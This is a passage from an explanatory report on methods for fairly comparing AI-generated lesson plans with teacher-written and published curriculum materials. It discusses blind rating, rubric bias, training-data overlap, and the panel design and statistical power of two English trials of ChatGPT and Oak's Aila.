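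Researchers would also have to check whether teachers believed the labels. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) points out that people may suspect AI wrote feedback that is labeled as human. The experiment delayed some AI-labeled feedback to match the 60-second wait for the human version, because an instant reply is a clue to the source. A fluent ten-page lesson plan would raise the same suspicion if teachers were told that a colleague wrote it during a lunch break.

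### Blind or informed rating

Blind rating is used because a plan should get the same score whoever wrote it. If an AI label lowers scores by half a point, an open comparison measures the raters' attitudes as well as the quality of the plans. Those attitudes could change within a year, which would change the scores even if the plans stayed the same.

The argument for informed rating is that knowing a plan's source helps careful reviewers decide what to check. Language models invent references, as GPT-4o did in the lessons for tutors. A reviewer who knows that ChatGPT wrote a plan might look up each book on its reading list, while a blind reviewer might assume that a colleague had used them all. Informed rating is also closer to ordinary use, because teachers who generate their own plans know that AI wrote them.

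This argument assumes that teachers check AI work more carefully, but the best available test found no sign that they do. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either a person or an AI system had given it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each saw work in their own subject and a checklist of which parts were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved either an 8 or a 2.

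When the 5 was too harsh, the average error in teachers' final marks was 22% larger if the 5 was labelled as AI-generated than if it was labelled as human. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers were therefore no more accurate with the AI label in either case, even though they rated AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, and most said they didn't want to use it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem capable and rigorous.

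Reviewing a lesson plan is a different task because a plan has no suggested score for the teacher to defer to, and few plans come with a checklist of their mistakes. Teachers may well be more alert to an invented book title than to a low mark. But the experiment shows that distrust of AI does not automatically lead to better checking, so supporters of informed rating need to show that it helps.

Researchers could plant errors in several plans, tell only half the teachers that AI wrote them, and count how many errors each group finds. If the teachers who were told find more errors, knowing the source is useful. If they give lower scores without finding more errors, knowing the source has made them harsher but not more careful.

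Reviewers comparing AI and human plans should score them blind first, because they can't forget who or what wrote a plan once they know. The researchers can then reveal this and let reviewers revise their scores, as long as they give a reason from the plan for each change. For example, a reviewer could take off two points after finding that a source cited in the plan doesn't exist, but not just because a plan they gave a 4 ten minutes earlier now feels generic.

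## AI lesson plans compared with standards-based curriculum materials

*Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated mathematics lessons with lessons by professional curriculum designers, which are harder to beat than trainee teachers' plans. Experienced teachers preferred the designers' plan in 64% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 56% of comparisons with a smaller model trained on expert lesson plans.

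Many of the designers' lessons were standards-based, meaning the developers wrote them to meet published learning standards and usually revised them after outside review. This makes them a demanding benchmark, but it also makes it hard to compare AI lesson plans with them fairly.

### How teachers chose between the plans

The researchers put together 400 queries covering kindergarten to high school. Each included a grade, a lesson title, two or three objectives, and a standard from the Common Core, the mathematics standards used in many US states. For each query, GPT-4 wrote a plan from prompts the team had refined, and LLaMA-2-13b wrote another after more training on expert-designed plans. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

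The comparison plans came from a database of open lesson plans, with sources such as Illustrative Mathematics, a free curriculum for all grades. A search program picked the closest match to each query. The AI plans had an advantage in matching the stated objectives because no designer had written the comparison plans for those queries.

Between March and July 2024, teachers with more than ten years' experience compared the plans in pairs without knowing the source. For each pair, they chose the better warm-up, main tasks and cool-down (the end of the lesson), and the plan they would be most likely to use. They didn't use a scored rubric.

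| | Human plan chosen over GPT-4 | Human plan chosen over LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Main tasks | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Cool-down | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Overall preference | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| All four choices, elementary | 61.5% | 64.9% |
| All four choices, middle school | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| All four choices, high school | About 59% | 40.8% |

A forced choice is quicker than a rubric, but it shows only which plan is better, not how good either plan is. Teachers could prefer the human plan 64% of the time whether both plans are excellent or both are unfit to teach.

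The human plans' lead over GPT-4's is probably not due to chance. It comes from 206 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 70% if the choices were independent. The interval for LLaMA-2, from 190 pairs, is about 49% to 63%, so its plans may have been just as popular as the human ones. Both intervals understate the uncertainty because only 16 teachers made all the choices.

Sarkar and colleagues do not report how often teachers agreed. They describe the 529 pairs in the final data as unique, so it seems that only one teacher judged each pair and agreement cannot be calculated. The 16 teachers were each supposed to judge 20 pairs, or 320 in total, so some must have judged many more. A teacher with strong views on group work could therefore have had a large influence on the result.

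The differences between grade levels are less reliable than the overall result. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a model with additional training can beat human designers in high school, where teachers chose LLaMA-2 over the human plans 59% of the time. But high school teachers also chose GPT-4 over LLaMA-2 (55%), and the study's totals imply that they chose the human plans over GPT-4 (about 59%). No ranking of the three fits all these results. Likely explanations are chance, since each comparison had between 38 and 65 pairs, and differences in teachers and topics between the comparisons.

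### How developers make and review a curriculum

A lesson from a published curriculum has usually been through several stages of development, testing and review that an AI plan has not. For example, teachers in ten states began field-testing units of OpenSciEd's free science curriculum in June 2018, according to BSCS, a science education organization. The first three units came out in August 2019, after receiving high ratings on the EQuIP rubric. OpenSciEd says its developers included experts in curriculum design, science education and data analysis. Each middle school unit, like the elementary units, had two EQuIP reviews, the first during the field test.

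In February 2023 the middle school program also earned the top rating from EdReports, an organization whose teams of teachers review published curricula. EdReports reviews have three stages, called gateways. The first two cover alignment with standards, and the third covers usability. According to EdReports' *understanding gateways*, a program must at least partially meet expectations at the first gateway to continue, and it gets a usability rating only if it fully meets expectations at both alignment gateways.

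Curriculum reviewers read every page of a program and spend five to ten hours a week on it for four to six months, according to INFOhio's *understanding the review process*. They meet often to agree on scores. Publishers then see a draft of the review and can submit counterevidence, according to EdReports' *Our Process*. Some states add their own checks. Massachusetts's education department (DESE), for example, reviews only programs that have already passed an independent gateway review.

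The publisher Pearson disputed EdReports' critical review of one of its mathematics programs, saying that EdReports had taken a "very narrow interpretation" of the Common Core's goals, according to LA School Report.

The reviews also cover year-long programs, not individual lessons. A top-rated program can include some dull lessons, and a researcher who draws one lesson from it may well get one of them. The rating isn't evidence that students learn more either, because the gateways assess alignment and usability. Researchers who use such a program as a comparator should therefore still have raters score its lessons, rather than assume they are excellent.

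### A lesson taken out of its unit

*An Initial Logic Model to Guide OpenSciEd Research* (Digital Promise, 2021) describes how students in OpenSciEd units keep returning to a puzzling event, called an anchoring phenomenon, to test their ideas against new evidence. A lesson in which students mostly list questions about hail may seem to lack substance by itself, even if the next five lessons depend on those questions. An AI plan written to stand alone doesn't have this disadvantage.

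In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics with problems written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three language models judged whether each problem was relevant to its unit, and people settled the disagreements. GPT-5.2's problems were judged relevant 99.9% of the time, compared with 85% for the curriculum's. The researchers checked 79 of the rejected curriculum problems by hand, and all of them were review problems. A good curriculum revisits earlier material on purpose, but judging one problem at a time counted this as a fault.

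The curriculum did much better than the models when the researchers compared the problems as a collection. About 49% of the curriculum's problems required students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models'. Problems that required students to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' output. Part of this gap comes from the setup, since the models wrote each problem without seeing the others, while the curriculum's writers could plan a varied set. When the researchers requested 20 different problems at once, the models' share of computation problems fell to 64%, still well above the curriculum's.

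The best solution is to compare whole units, with the AI tool writing every lesson in sequence, but this takes a lot of reading. Sarkar and colleagues allowed an hour for two pairs of plans, or about 15 minutes per plan. At that rate, reading two 15-lesson units would take seven and a half hours. A teacher with ten hours could compare 20 pairs of lessons but only one pair of units, so 16 teachers could compare only 16 pairs of units.

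A less time-consuming option is to give raters a unit overview and the lessons immediately before and after the one they are scoring. The AI tool must also write an overview and neighboring lessons, because otherwise raters will know that the plan with this context is the published one. This adds perhaps half an hour of reading per plan, and raters would still not see most of the unit.

### Criteria that favor one side

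The OpenSciEd developers received EQuIP feedback before they released their units, so a high EQuIP score partly shows that they revised their work to fit the rubric. An AI plan written without the rubric would be at a disadvantage even if it taught the same science equally well.

The criteria can also favor the AI material. *COGENT* (2025) built GPT-4o's instructions around curriculum standards, and experts then rated the resulting science reading passages above human-written ones for curriculum alignment. That result is useful to anyone who wants passages that match those standards, but it's a poor test of overall quality if the human writers had other aims, such as telling a good story. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' judges checked relevance against the same kind of unit description the models had received as instructions.

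In *Scaffolding Middle-School Mathematics Curricula With Large Language Models*, Malik, Abdi and colleagues (2024) ran another comparison in which the original curriculum was at a disadvantage. They asked two expert teachers to write a new warm-up for each of ten sixth-grade lessons from Illustrative Mathematics. The teachers had to imagine a class with half the students below grade level and help those students recall what they needed for the lesson. A language model wrote warm-ups for the same purpose, and in one version it was given the curriculum's own warm-up to work from.

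Fifty evaluators, nearly all current or former mathematics teachers, then made 500 comparisons, each between an expert's warm-up and either an AI warm-up or the original. In the table, 2 means "much more" in favor of the AI or original warm-up, −2 means "much more" in favor of the expert's, and 0 is a tie.

| Criterion | AI warm-up, based on the original | Original curriculum warm-up |
|---|---|---|
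| Alignment with learning objectives | 0.64 | −0.33 |
| Accessibility for students below grade level | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Readiness for classroom use | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Preference | 0.55 | −0.12 |

The AI warm-ups beat the experts' on all four criteria. The original warm-ups were significantly worse than the experts' only on alignment. No one compared the AI warm-ups directly with the originals, but these results suggest that teachers would have preferred the AI versions.

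This is good evidence that a language model can adapt a curriculum for students who have fallen behind, at least for this short task, but much weaker evidence that the model writes better warm-ups than the curriculum's developers. The experts and the model wrote for a class with many struggling students, and one criterion was how well the warm-up suited such students, whereas the developers had a different class in mind. Some of the developers' warm-ups may also prepare students for a later lesson, which would make them look poorly aligned with the current lesson's objective.

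Researchers could have two panels score both the AI lesson plans and the curriculum materials, one using the curriculum's rubric and the other using a rubric based on what the AI tool's makers say it is for. If the same materials score higher on both rubrics, the choice of rubric isn't deciding the result. This doubles the scoring, and each set of materials may score higher on a different rubric.

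They could also give the AI tool the rubric and let it revise its plan after feedback, as the developers did. This would make the comparison more even, but the results would apply only to teachers who prompt this carefully. As with the civics prompts, raters would need to check that the revised plan had better tasks and not just more of the rubric's vocabulary.

### AI models that have already seen the curriculum

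Illustrative Mathematics is free to read online, and its license lets anyone copy it. Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of its problems from the web and released them as a dataset with their paper, *Evaluating Language Model Math Reasoning via Grounding in Educational Curricula*. Companies that train language models on web text have very likely collected them too.

If an AI lesson closely follows one from the model's training data, a score equal to the curriculum's is weak evidence that the model can plan lessons. The model could do much worse on a topic that no good free curriculum covers. This concern applies especially to the LLaMA-2 plans, because the researchers trained that model on expert-designed lessons and don't say whether they excluded the comparison lessons.

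Tan and colleagues separated training and test material better. They gave smaller models additional training on 10 of the 20 Illustrative Mathematics units and tested them on the other 10. The models therefore could not copy test problems from the additional training, although they may have seen those problems earlier, in the web text used for their initial training. The split also halved the material available for the additional training.

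A stricter test would use a curriculum developer's unreleased units, or units released after the model's training data ends. Few such units exist, and an unreleased one may be less polished because it hasn't finished field testing and review. Researchers could also search each AI plan for long passages that match the published lesson. This is easy, but it misses borrowed ideas that have been reworded.

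Some tools are designed to work from an existing curriculum, so it makes no sense to withhold it from the model. For example, the research group Stanford EduNLP has built Coteach.ai, an assistant that helps teachers adapt Illustrative Mathematics lessons and is used by about 1,000 educators. Researchers should ask whether an adapted lesson suits a particular class better than the original, or better than what the teacher could produce in the same time.

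The material a model is given can strongly affect its plans. *AI Predicting Lesson Plans* reports that ChatGPT-o3 produced plans much like those of two high school mathematics teachers when given other plans by the same teachers and interviews with them. But access to the curriculum made little difference to Malik and colleagues' warm-ups. Versions written without the original scored 0.50 for preference and those written with it scored 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. Either the original added little that the lesson goals didn't already provide, or the model's training had already covered the curriculum well enough.

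### Layout and teacher notes

Published lessons often come with long notes for the teacher, such as the purpose of each activity and the answers to expect from students. They may also have worksheets and slides. A chatbot asked for a lesson plan usually gives a page or two of headings and bullet points. The two would be easy to tell apart in their original form.

Sarkar and colleagues put every plan into the same sections, and Malik and colleagues put every warm-up on the same slide template. Both are sensible ways to stop raters from judging the design, but a shared layout can remove part of what makes a curriculum useful. For example, a new teacher might learn more from a note about a common misunderstanding of negative numbers than from the activity itself.

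The layout could also explain why teachers preferred the AI plans' cool-downs. Illustrative Mathematics lessons usually end with a class discussion that draws the ideas together, and then a cool-down, a short task that students do alone. If the researchers put only the task in the cool-down section, teachers were comparing a single exit question with an AI-written lesson conclusion. Sarkar and colleagues instead credit the models' ability to write structured, reflective summaries. They could test both explanations by moving the class discussion into the cool-down section and asking teachers to choose again.

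One panel could rate the lessons blind, in a shared layout, while a second panel received everything that comes with each lesson and rated how well its members could teach from it. The second panel could judge the notes, but its ratings would probably not be blind, and the study would need twice as many raters.

### Naming a standard and teaching it

A chatbot can label a lesson with any Common Core standard, but the lesson may not have students do what the standard describes. EdReports reviewers look for this problem in published programs too, checking both whether each standard appears and how deeply the materials cover it.

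Lucy and colleagues had 16 teachers from EdReports check 300 AI-written mathematics problems against the standards that the models had been told to follow. The teachers judged that 52% of GPT-4's problems fully matched the standard and 33% partly matched it. They judged that 19% of Llama-2's problems fully matched. GPT-4 classified 96% of its own problems as full matches.

The teachers' explanations identify mismatches with the standards that a quick check would miss. One standard requires fluent addition and subtraction within 100, but the problem had only addition. Another requires students to know the formulas for the area and circumference of a circle, but the problem included them. A first-grade problem had a total above the limit of 20.

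Newer models seem to do better, although the evidence is not strong. In *EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025), about 92% to 93% of the word problems that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 wrote for grades 3 to 5 met all four criteria, including alignment with a Virginia standard. The prompts included eight good examples for the standard, which most teachers wouldn't supply. Another language model judged the problems, and its agreement with human raters was low (kappa of 0.30). The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa of 0.34). In an earlier stage of the project, pairs of teachers agreed on alignment for 75% of problems.

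Neither study shows that published material is better aligned. Lucy and colleagues assumed the publishers' labels were correct for the human-written problems and did not ask the teachers whether those problems fully matched their standards. Some would probably have failed that check because, as the researchers point out, a curriculum may use several problems to cover one standard. A problem with only addition is fine if the next one has subtraction.

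A fairer test would remove the stated standards from AI-generated and published lessons, mix the lessons together, and have reviewers list what students must do in each. Someone else could then compare the lists with each part of the standard. Both kinds of lesson would be judged the same way, and the stated standards could not influence the reviewers. The main cost is expert time. Teachers in Lucy and colleagues' study took 5 to 15 minutes per problem at $50 an hour, so checking 300 problems once would take 25 to 75 hours and cost $1,250 to $3,750. Whole lessons would take considerably longer, and measuring agreement between reviewers would require a second reviewer for at least some of them.

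### Years of revision against one draft

The first OpenSciEd units were released to the public 14 months after field testing began. GPT-4 wrote its plans for Sarkar and colleagues without classroom feedback, so all of them were first drafts.

The simplest way to reduce the difference between AI lesson plans and standards-based materials is to generate several plans and let a teacher pick the best. This takes little time, but it helps only if the plans differ meaningfully. In *ChatGPT’s pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel generated 45 eighth-grade probability lessons with ChatGPT-4. The model favored direct instruction whether the prompt described a successful school, a struggling school or no particular school, so a teacher who wanted an inquiry lesson might have read many of the plans without finding one.

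Researchers could instead give teachers 20 minutes to edit each AI plan, then have raters score the plan before and after editing. This is closer to how a careful teacher would use the tool. But the score after editing depends on the editor as well as the model, so several teachers would have to edit each plan. With three editors for each of 30 plans, the editing alone would take 30 hours.

To compare AI drafts with human drafts, researchers would need the versions of a curriculum that its developers wrote before field testing. Developers may not want to share unfinished work. The comparison would interest a publisher considering using AI to draft units, but it would be of little use to a school, which can't choose the unfinished version.

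### What teachers would use otherwise

Many teachers who use AI to plan a lesson would not otherwise have taught a polished one. A science teacher told Education Week (2019) that before her school tried OpenSciEd, she and her colleagues were "trying to create something out of nothing". The expert teachers Malik and colleagues interviewed had a published curriculum but still filled gaps with material from sites such as Teachers Pay Teachers. An AI plan that is worse than Illustrative Mathematics can still be better than what these teachers would otherwise use.

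Suppose that on some rubric, a published lesson scores 3.5 out of 4, an AI plan 3.0, and a lesson improvised the night before 2.4. Switching to AI plans would lower lesson scores by 0.5 points at a school that uses the published curriculum, but raise them by 0.6 at a school where teachers improvise. A study that compared AI plans only with published lessons would discourage both schools from using AI, even though the second would get higher-scoring lessons.

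The right comparator therefore depends on the decision.

| Decision | Comparator |
|---|---|
| A district is choosing materials for a whole year | A full published program, taught in order |
| A teacher has a curriculum, but many students are behind | The curriculum lesson, adapted by the teacher in the same amount of time |
| A teacher has no curriculum and needs a lesson for tomorrow | The lesson the teacher would write or download that evening |
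| A publisher is thinking of drafting units with AI | Its own writers' drafts before field testing |

Good curricula are now free, so a teacher with no lesson for tomorrow can download one from Illustrative Mathematics or OpenSciEd instead of improvising or using AI. Sarkar and colleagues' study is relevant to this choice because its human-written plans were search results, not lessons taught in sequence. Its results therefore apply more to a teacher looking for a single lesson than to a district choosing a program. For that teacher, the closest match from a good database was usually better than GPT-4's plan, even though GPT-4 had written its plan for the exact objectives. But the researchers used their own search program to find the matches, and a teacher using a general search engine might not find the same lesson.

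To find out what teachers would really use, researchers could ask 50 of them for whatever they taught last time on a given topic, including downloads and half-page notes. Other teachers could then compare this material with AI plans and published lessons on the same topic. Volunteers might send only their best work, which would make ordinary planning look better than it is. If researchers chose the topic after teachers had agreed to take part and asked for the material the same day, teachers would have less time to improve it.

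## Blind teacher panels in two English trials of AI lesson planning

In two randomized trials in England, some teachers prepared their ordinary lessons with an AI tool and others prepared theirs without it, so the trials compared AI-assisted lessons with ones that schools really used. In both trials, the teachers with the AI tool spent less time planning, and reviewers who didn't know which group had made the materials found no sign of lower quality. The evidence on quality is much weaker than the evidence on time, partly because teachers used AI for only a small part of their planning.

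### Planning time in the ChatGPT trial

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran both trials for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in schools. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first, which had 259 science teachers in 68 schools. For ten weeks in summer 2024, teachers in half the schools used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. Teachers in the other schools avoided all generative AI. The trial used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 when the researchers designed the study and later gave limited access to GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both.

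In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the comparison group's 81.5 minutes. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups were very different at the start. However, teachers knew which group they were in and recorded their own time in a weekly diary, so their expectations may have affected what they wrote.

The saving is surprisingly large given how little the teachers used ChatGPT. NFER says they typically used it for a single activity in a third of lessons. If those lessons took an average time to prepare, they accounted for about 27 of the 81.5 minutes, and ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all of that time. More likely, teachers used it for the lessons that needed the most work, since many departments already had slides and worksheets for the rest.

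### The plan for ranking 40 lessons

In the study plan for the trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues describe how they intended to measure quality:

1. Each teacher sends in all the materials for three lessons taught in the last five weeks.
2. The researchers pick 40 lessons at random, 20 from each group, with no more than one from any school.
3. Five experienced science teachers each score 16 lessons on their own, so that every lesson gets two scores.
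4. The researchers average the two scores and sort the lessons into five groups, from the highest scores to the lowest.
5. At a workshop, the panel discusses every lesson and agrees on a final score. A majority vote settles ties, and the panel considers whether the best and worst lessons in each group belong in a different one.
6. The lessons get ranks from 1 to 40, and the researchers compare the ranks of the two groups.

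The four criteria were clarity, how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding, suitability for the class's age and ability, and the quality and accuracy of the science. Each was worth five points, for a total of 20. Supporters of inquiry and of explicit instruction could probably both accept these criteria, unlike those in the civics study. The two groups might still disagree about which activities engage pupils.

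For the last step, the researchers chose a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every ChatGPT lesson with every comparison lesson and counts how often each group's lesson ranks better. Twenty lessons per group make 400 pairs. If the groups are equally good, each group's lesson should rank better in about 200 pairs. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if one group's lesson ranks better in at least 273.

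Like the teachers' choices between mathematics lessons, the ranks show which lessons the panel preferred but not how good any of them were.

### Thirty lessons instead of 40

The panel ranked 30 lessons, 15 from each group, according to *History with HAL 9000*, a commentary on the full report by Miller, a school research leader. Three of the five panelists had taught science for more than 20 years, and the other two were earlier in their careers. NFER told them to judge only the materials and not to imagine how they would teach the lesson.

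Roy and colleagues found "no evidence to suggest" that quality differed between the groups. In their summary, they don't say which group ranked higher or by how much, and they give no statistic for how closely the panelists agreed before the workshop.

The panel questioned the science in three cases, but the researchers checked the teachers' ChatGPT transcripts and found no inaccuracies, so any real mistakes must have come from somewhere else, such as the teacher or an old worksheet. This check is useful, and most studies of AI lessons can't make it because they have no record of who wrote what. However, it covers only the problems the panel noticed.

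Miller also reports the teachers' own views. Of the 69 who completed the final survey, 52% said the quality of their resources was similar, 26% said it was higher and 22% said it was slightly lower. These teachers knew how they had made the materials, so their opinions can't replace the blind ranking, but they don't suggest a large change in quality either.

### What a panel can detect with 15 lessons per group

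Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of $n$ lessons, the smallest gap that a study can detect this reliably, in standard deviations of lesson quality, is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power. The formula gives 0.89 for the planned 20 lessons per group and 1.02 for the actual 15. A correction for small samples raises these to about 0.9 and 1.05.

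A gap of a full standard deviation is very large for teaching materials. The table shows how often the trial would have detected smaller gaps. The figures are for a t-test, and a Mann-Whitney test usually has slightly less power.

| True gap (standard deviations) | How often a lesson from the better group beats one from the other | Power with 15 per group | Power with 20 per group | Lessons per group for 80% power |
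|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 13% | 15% | 175 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 26% | 34% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 56% | 69% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 76% | 75% | 87% | 17 |

The human music lessons in Cooper's study scored 0.44 standard deviations above the AI ones. If ChatGPT had made the science lessons worse by that much, this trial would have had about a one in five chance of detecting the difference.

A confidence interval would show the uncertainty more clearly than the phrase "no evidence". With 15 lessons per group, the 95% interval would run from about 0.75 standard deviations worse to 0.75 better, even if both groups had the same average score. A head of science could reasonably conclude from this that we don't yet know whether there is a difference.

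The researchers chose the trial's size to detect differences in planning time. With 68 schools, they expected to be able to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, even after some teachers dropped out. The trial was therefore more than three times as sensitive to a change in planning time as to a change in quality.

Errors in the panel's scores make small gaps in quality even harder to find. If the ICC for the average of two reviewers' scores is 0.64, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in real quality shrinks to 0.4 in the scores, because random disagreement between reviewers adds to the spread. Using two reviewers per lesson is still sensible, since the trial's main problem was having too few lessons.

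Some accounts of the trial make the finding on quality sound stronger than it was. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by the trial's funder, EEF, says that teachers could save time "without reducing the quality of their lessons". EEF gave the trial a high security rating, its measure of how far readers can trust a result, but the summary gives that rating after the result on time. Schools Week's *Can ChatGPT help tackle teacher workload?* is more careful, saying that the finding on quality came from a limited sample and calling for caution.

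### Lessons that teachers chose to send

Poet and Aston, two of the researchers, write in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that they received fewer resources than they had hoped and that teachers probably sent the ones they were happiest with.

Selection can hide a loss of quality even if both groups select lessons in the same way. If ChatGPT had no effect on a teacher's best lessons but made the hurried ones worse, the panel would see good lessons from both groups and miss the damage. One of the most common uses of ChatGPT in the trial was preparing cover work, which pupils do when their teacher is away, and few teachers would choose a cover lesson as an example of their work. Selection could also hide a benefit if ChatGPT mainly improved lessons that would otherwise have been poor.

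The two groups may also have chosen which materials to send in different ways. Some teachers in the ChatGPT group may have sent the lessons in which it helped most, while others may have held back anything that looked AI-written. Random assignment doesn't protect against this, because it balances the full groups, not the smaller number of teachers who sent materials.

The lessons may not have been independent either. The study plan allowed the researchers to take two lessons from a school if fewer than 40 schools sent materials. If they did, the 15 lessons in a group could have come from as few as eight schools, and colleagues who share slides will produce similar lessons.

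The researchers could have reduced the selection problem by specifying which lesson to send, for example the first one each teacher taught on the Tuesday of week eight. Some teachers would have ignored the request, but the researchers could have counted them and checked whether more were missing from one group. The trial paid schools £30 for each teacher who sent three lessons, and a larger payment might have helped.

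### One activity in a third of lessons

The panel compared two groups of teachers. Most lessons in the ChatGPT group probably involved little or no AI, although the study was planned on the assumption that ChatGPT had produced that group's materials. If the 15 lessons were typical of the group's teaching, ChatGPT had contributed to only about five of them, usually by supplying a quiz or an idea for an activity.

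Low use of ChatGPT dilutes any effect it has on a group's average lesson quality. If using ChatGPT lowered a lesson's quality by 0.6 standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.2, because two-thirds of the lessons would be unaffected. With 15 lessons per group, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 is less than one in ten.

A standard correction is to divide the difference between the groups by the difference in how often they used the tool:

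$$\text{effect per lesson} = \frac{\text{difference between groups}}{\text{difference in share of lessons using AI}}$$

The correction also widens the interval from 0.75 standard deviations either side of zero to about 2.25, so it rules out almost no plausible effect. The correction assumes, too, that ChatGPT affects only the lessons in which teachers use it. That may be wrong, since some teachers spent the time they saved preparing other lessons.

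Ready-made materials dilute the effect further. According to the full report, which Miller quotes, seven of the case study schools planned centrally and two left planning to individual teachers. If a department's slides make up most of a lesson in both groups, the panel will mainly compare one department's slides with another's.

The group comparison measures the effect of offering ChatGPT, so none of this matters to a head teacher who expects staff to use it as lightly as the teachers in the trial did. Those teachers also checked and adapted what ChatGPT produced. As Miller says, the trial doesn't show that AI-generated lessons are as good as teachers' lessons, so its result doesn't justify having a model write whole units.

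### How the workshop ties the ranks together

Discussion can correct a reviewer who has missed an error, but it also makes the final ranks depend on one another. If one panelist argues early in the workshop that long quizzes don't engage pupils, and persuades the other four, they will probably mark down quizzes in later lessons too. Teachers who used ChatGPT often had it write quizzes, so several of their lessons could fall in the ranking because of one argument.

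A Mann-Whitney test accounts for the ordinary dependence between ranks, in which one lesson can rise only if another falls, but not for the chance that a different panel would have had a different argument, or none. Blinding prevents the panel from deliberately favoring one group, but it can't prevent this variation between panels.

The first scores can also leave a lesson in the wrong group. Each panelist reads only some of the lessons, so a lesson that goes to the two strictest panelists starts in a lower group than it deserves. Under the plan, the panel considers moving the best and worst lessons in each group, so a misplaced lesson in the middle of its group is likely to stay there.

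The researchers could avoid both problems by basing the main analysis on the independent scores, adjusted for each panelist's severity, and reporting the workshop ranks as a second result. If the two agreed, readers could be more confident that the discussion hadn't decided the outcome. Independent scoring is also easier to expand. With 175 lessons per group and two readings of each, 44 teachers could finish by scoring 16 lessons each, but no workshop could discuss and rank all 350.

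### The Aila trial

The second trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. Oak also has an automated scorer for Aila's lessons. EEF's October 2026 press release, *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, reports that 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to 11 took part, across 108 schools. The trial ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025.

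Teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, and those in the comparison group spent about 3.3 hours, according to EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. This was a saving of roughly 49 minutes a week, or 24%. The benefits were greatest for newer teachers, those less sure of their subject or teaching knowledge, and those confident with technology.

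Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and 19% of the group never used it. Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which most teachers rarely needed to do. The low use is more striking because the trial was open only to teachers who expected to create at least some resources from scratch (NFER, 2025).

In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, a podcast with Oak's chief executive, Hills and Henkel (2026) say that the entire saving came from that 7% of lessons. Seven percent of the comparison group's planning time is 14 minutes, but the saving was 49 minutes. Even if Aila had cut the planning time for those lessons to zero, they would normally have to take three and a half times as long to plan as an average lesson. That is possible, because many lessons need almost no planning, but other causes may have contributed to the saving.

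When EEF announced the trial, it said an independent panel would judge quality without knowing whether teachers had used Aila. EEF's summary of the results says the Aila group's resources were "no worse" than the other group's. It doesn't give the number of lessons or reviewers, the criteria, or how much worse the resources could have been and still counted as "no worse". Hills and Henkel describe the result as "no difference", which doesn't mean the same as "no worse".

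### Testing whether lessons are "no worse"

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two groups are equal and look for evidence against this. The ChatGPT trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), gives the hypothesis that quality "will not be equal". A small or badly run study will often fail to find a difference, so this kind of test makes it easy to find "no evidence" of harm.

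A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the AI lessons are worse by at least some margin, $\Delta$, and looks for evidence against that:

$$H_0: \mu_{\text{AI}} - \mu_{\text{comparison}} \le -\Delta \qquad H_1: \mu_{\text{AI}} - \mu_{\text{comparison}} > -\Delta$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average quality. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies above $-\Delta$. The table shows three made-up results with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations.

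| Difference (AI minus comparison) | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 | No significant difference | No worse |
| −0.05 | −0.80 to 0.70 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| −0.15 | −0.28 to −0.02 | Significantly worse | No worse |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the first two rows, but only the first is good news for a school. The second row's estimate is about as precise as the one from the ChatGPT trial's panel. In the third row, the AI lessons are almost certainly slightly worse, but by less than the margin, so they still count as "no worse".

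The margin is a judgement about how much quality a school would give up to save time. If scores out of 20 had a standard deviation of three points, a margin of 0.3 standard deviations would be about one point. Some teachers would accept that loss to save 49 minutes a week, and others would refuse if the lost point was for accuracy. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the scores, because otherwise they can choose one that their result satisfies.

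A stricter margin requires a larger sample. If the two groups are equally good, a study needs about 175 lessons per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.3, and about 390 with a margin of 0.2. The study needs more lessons if several come from the same teacher or school.

#### Low use makes the test easier to pass

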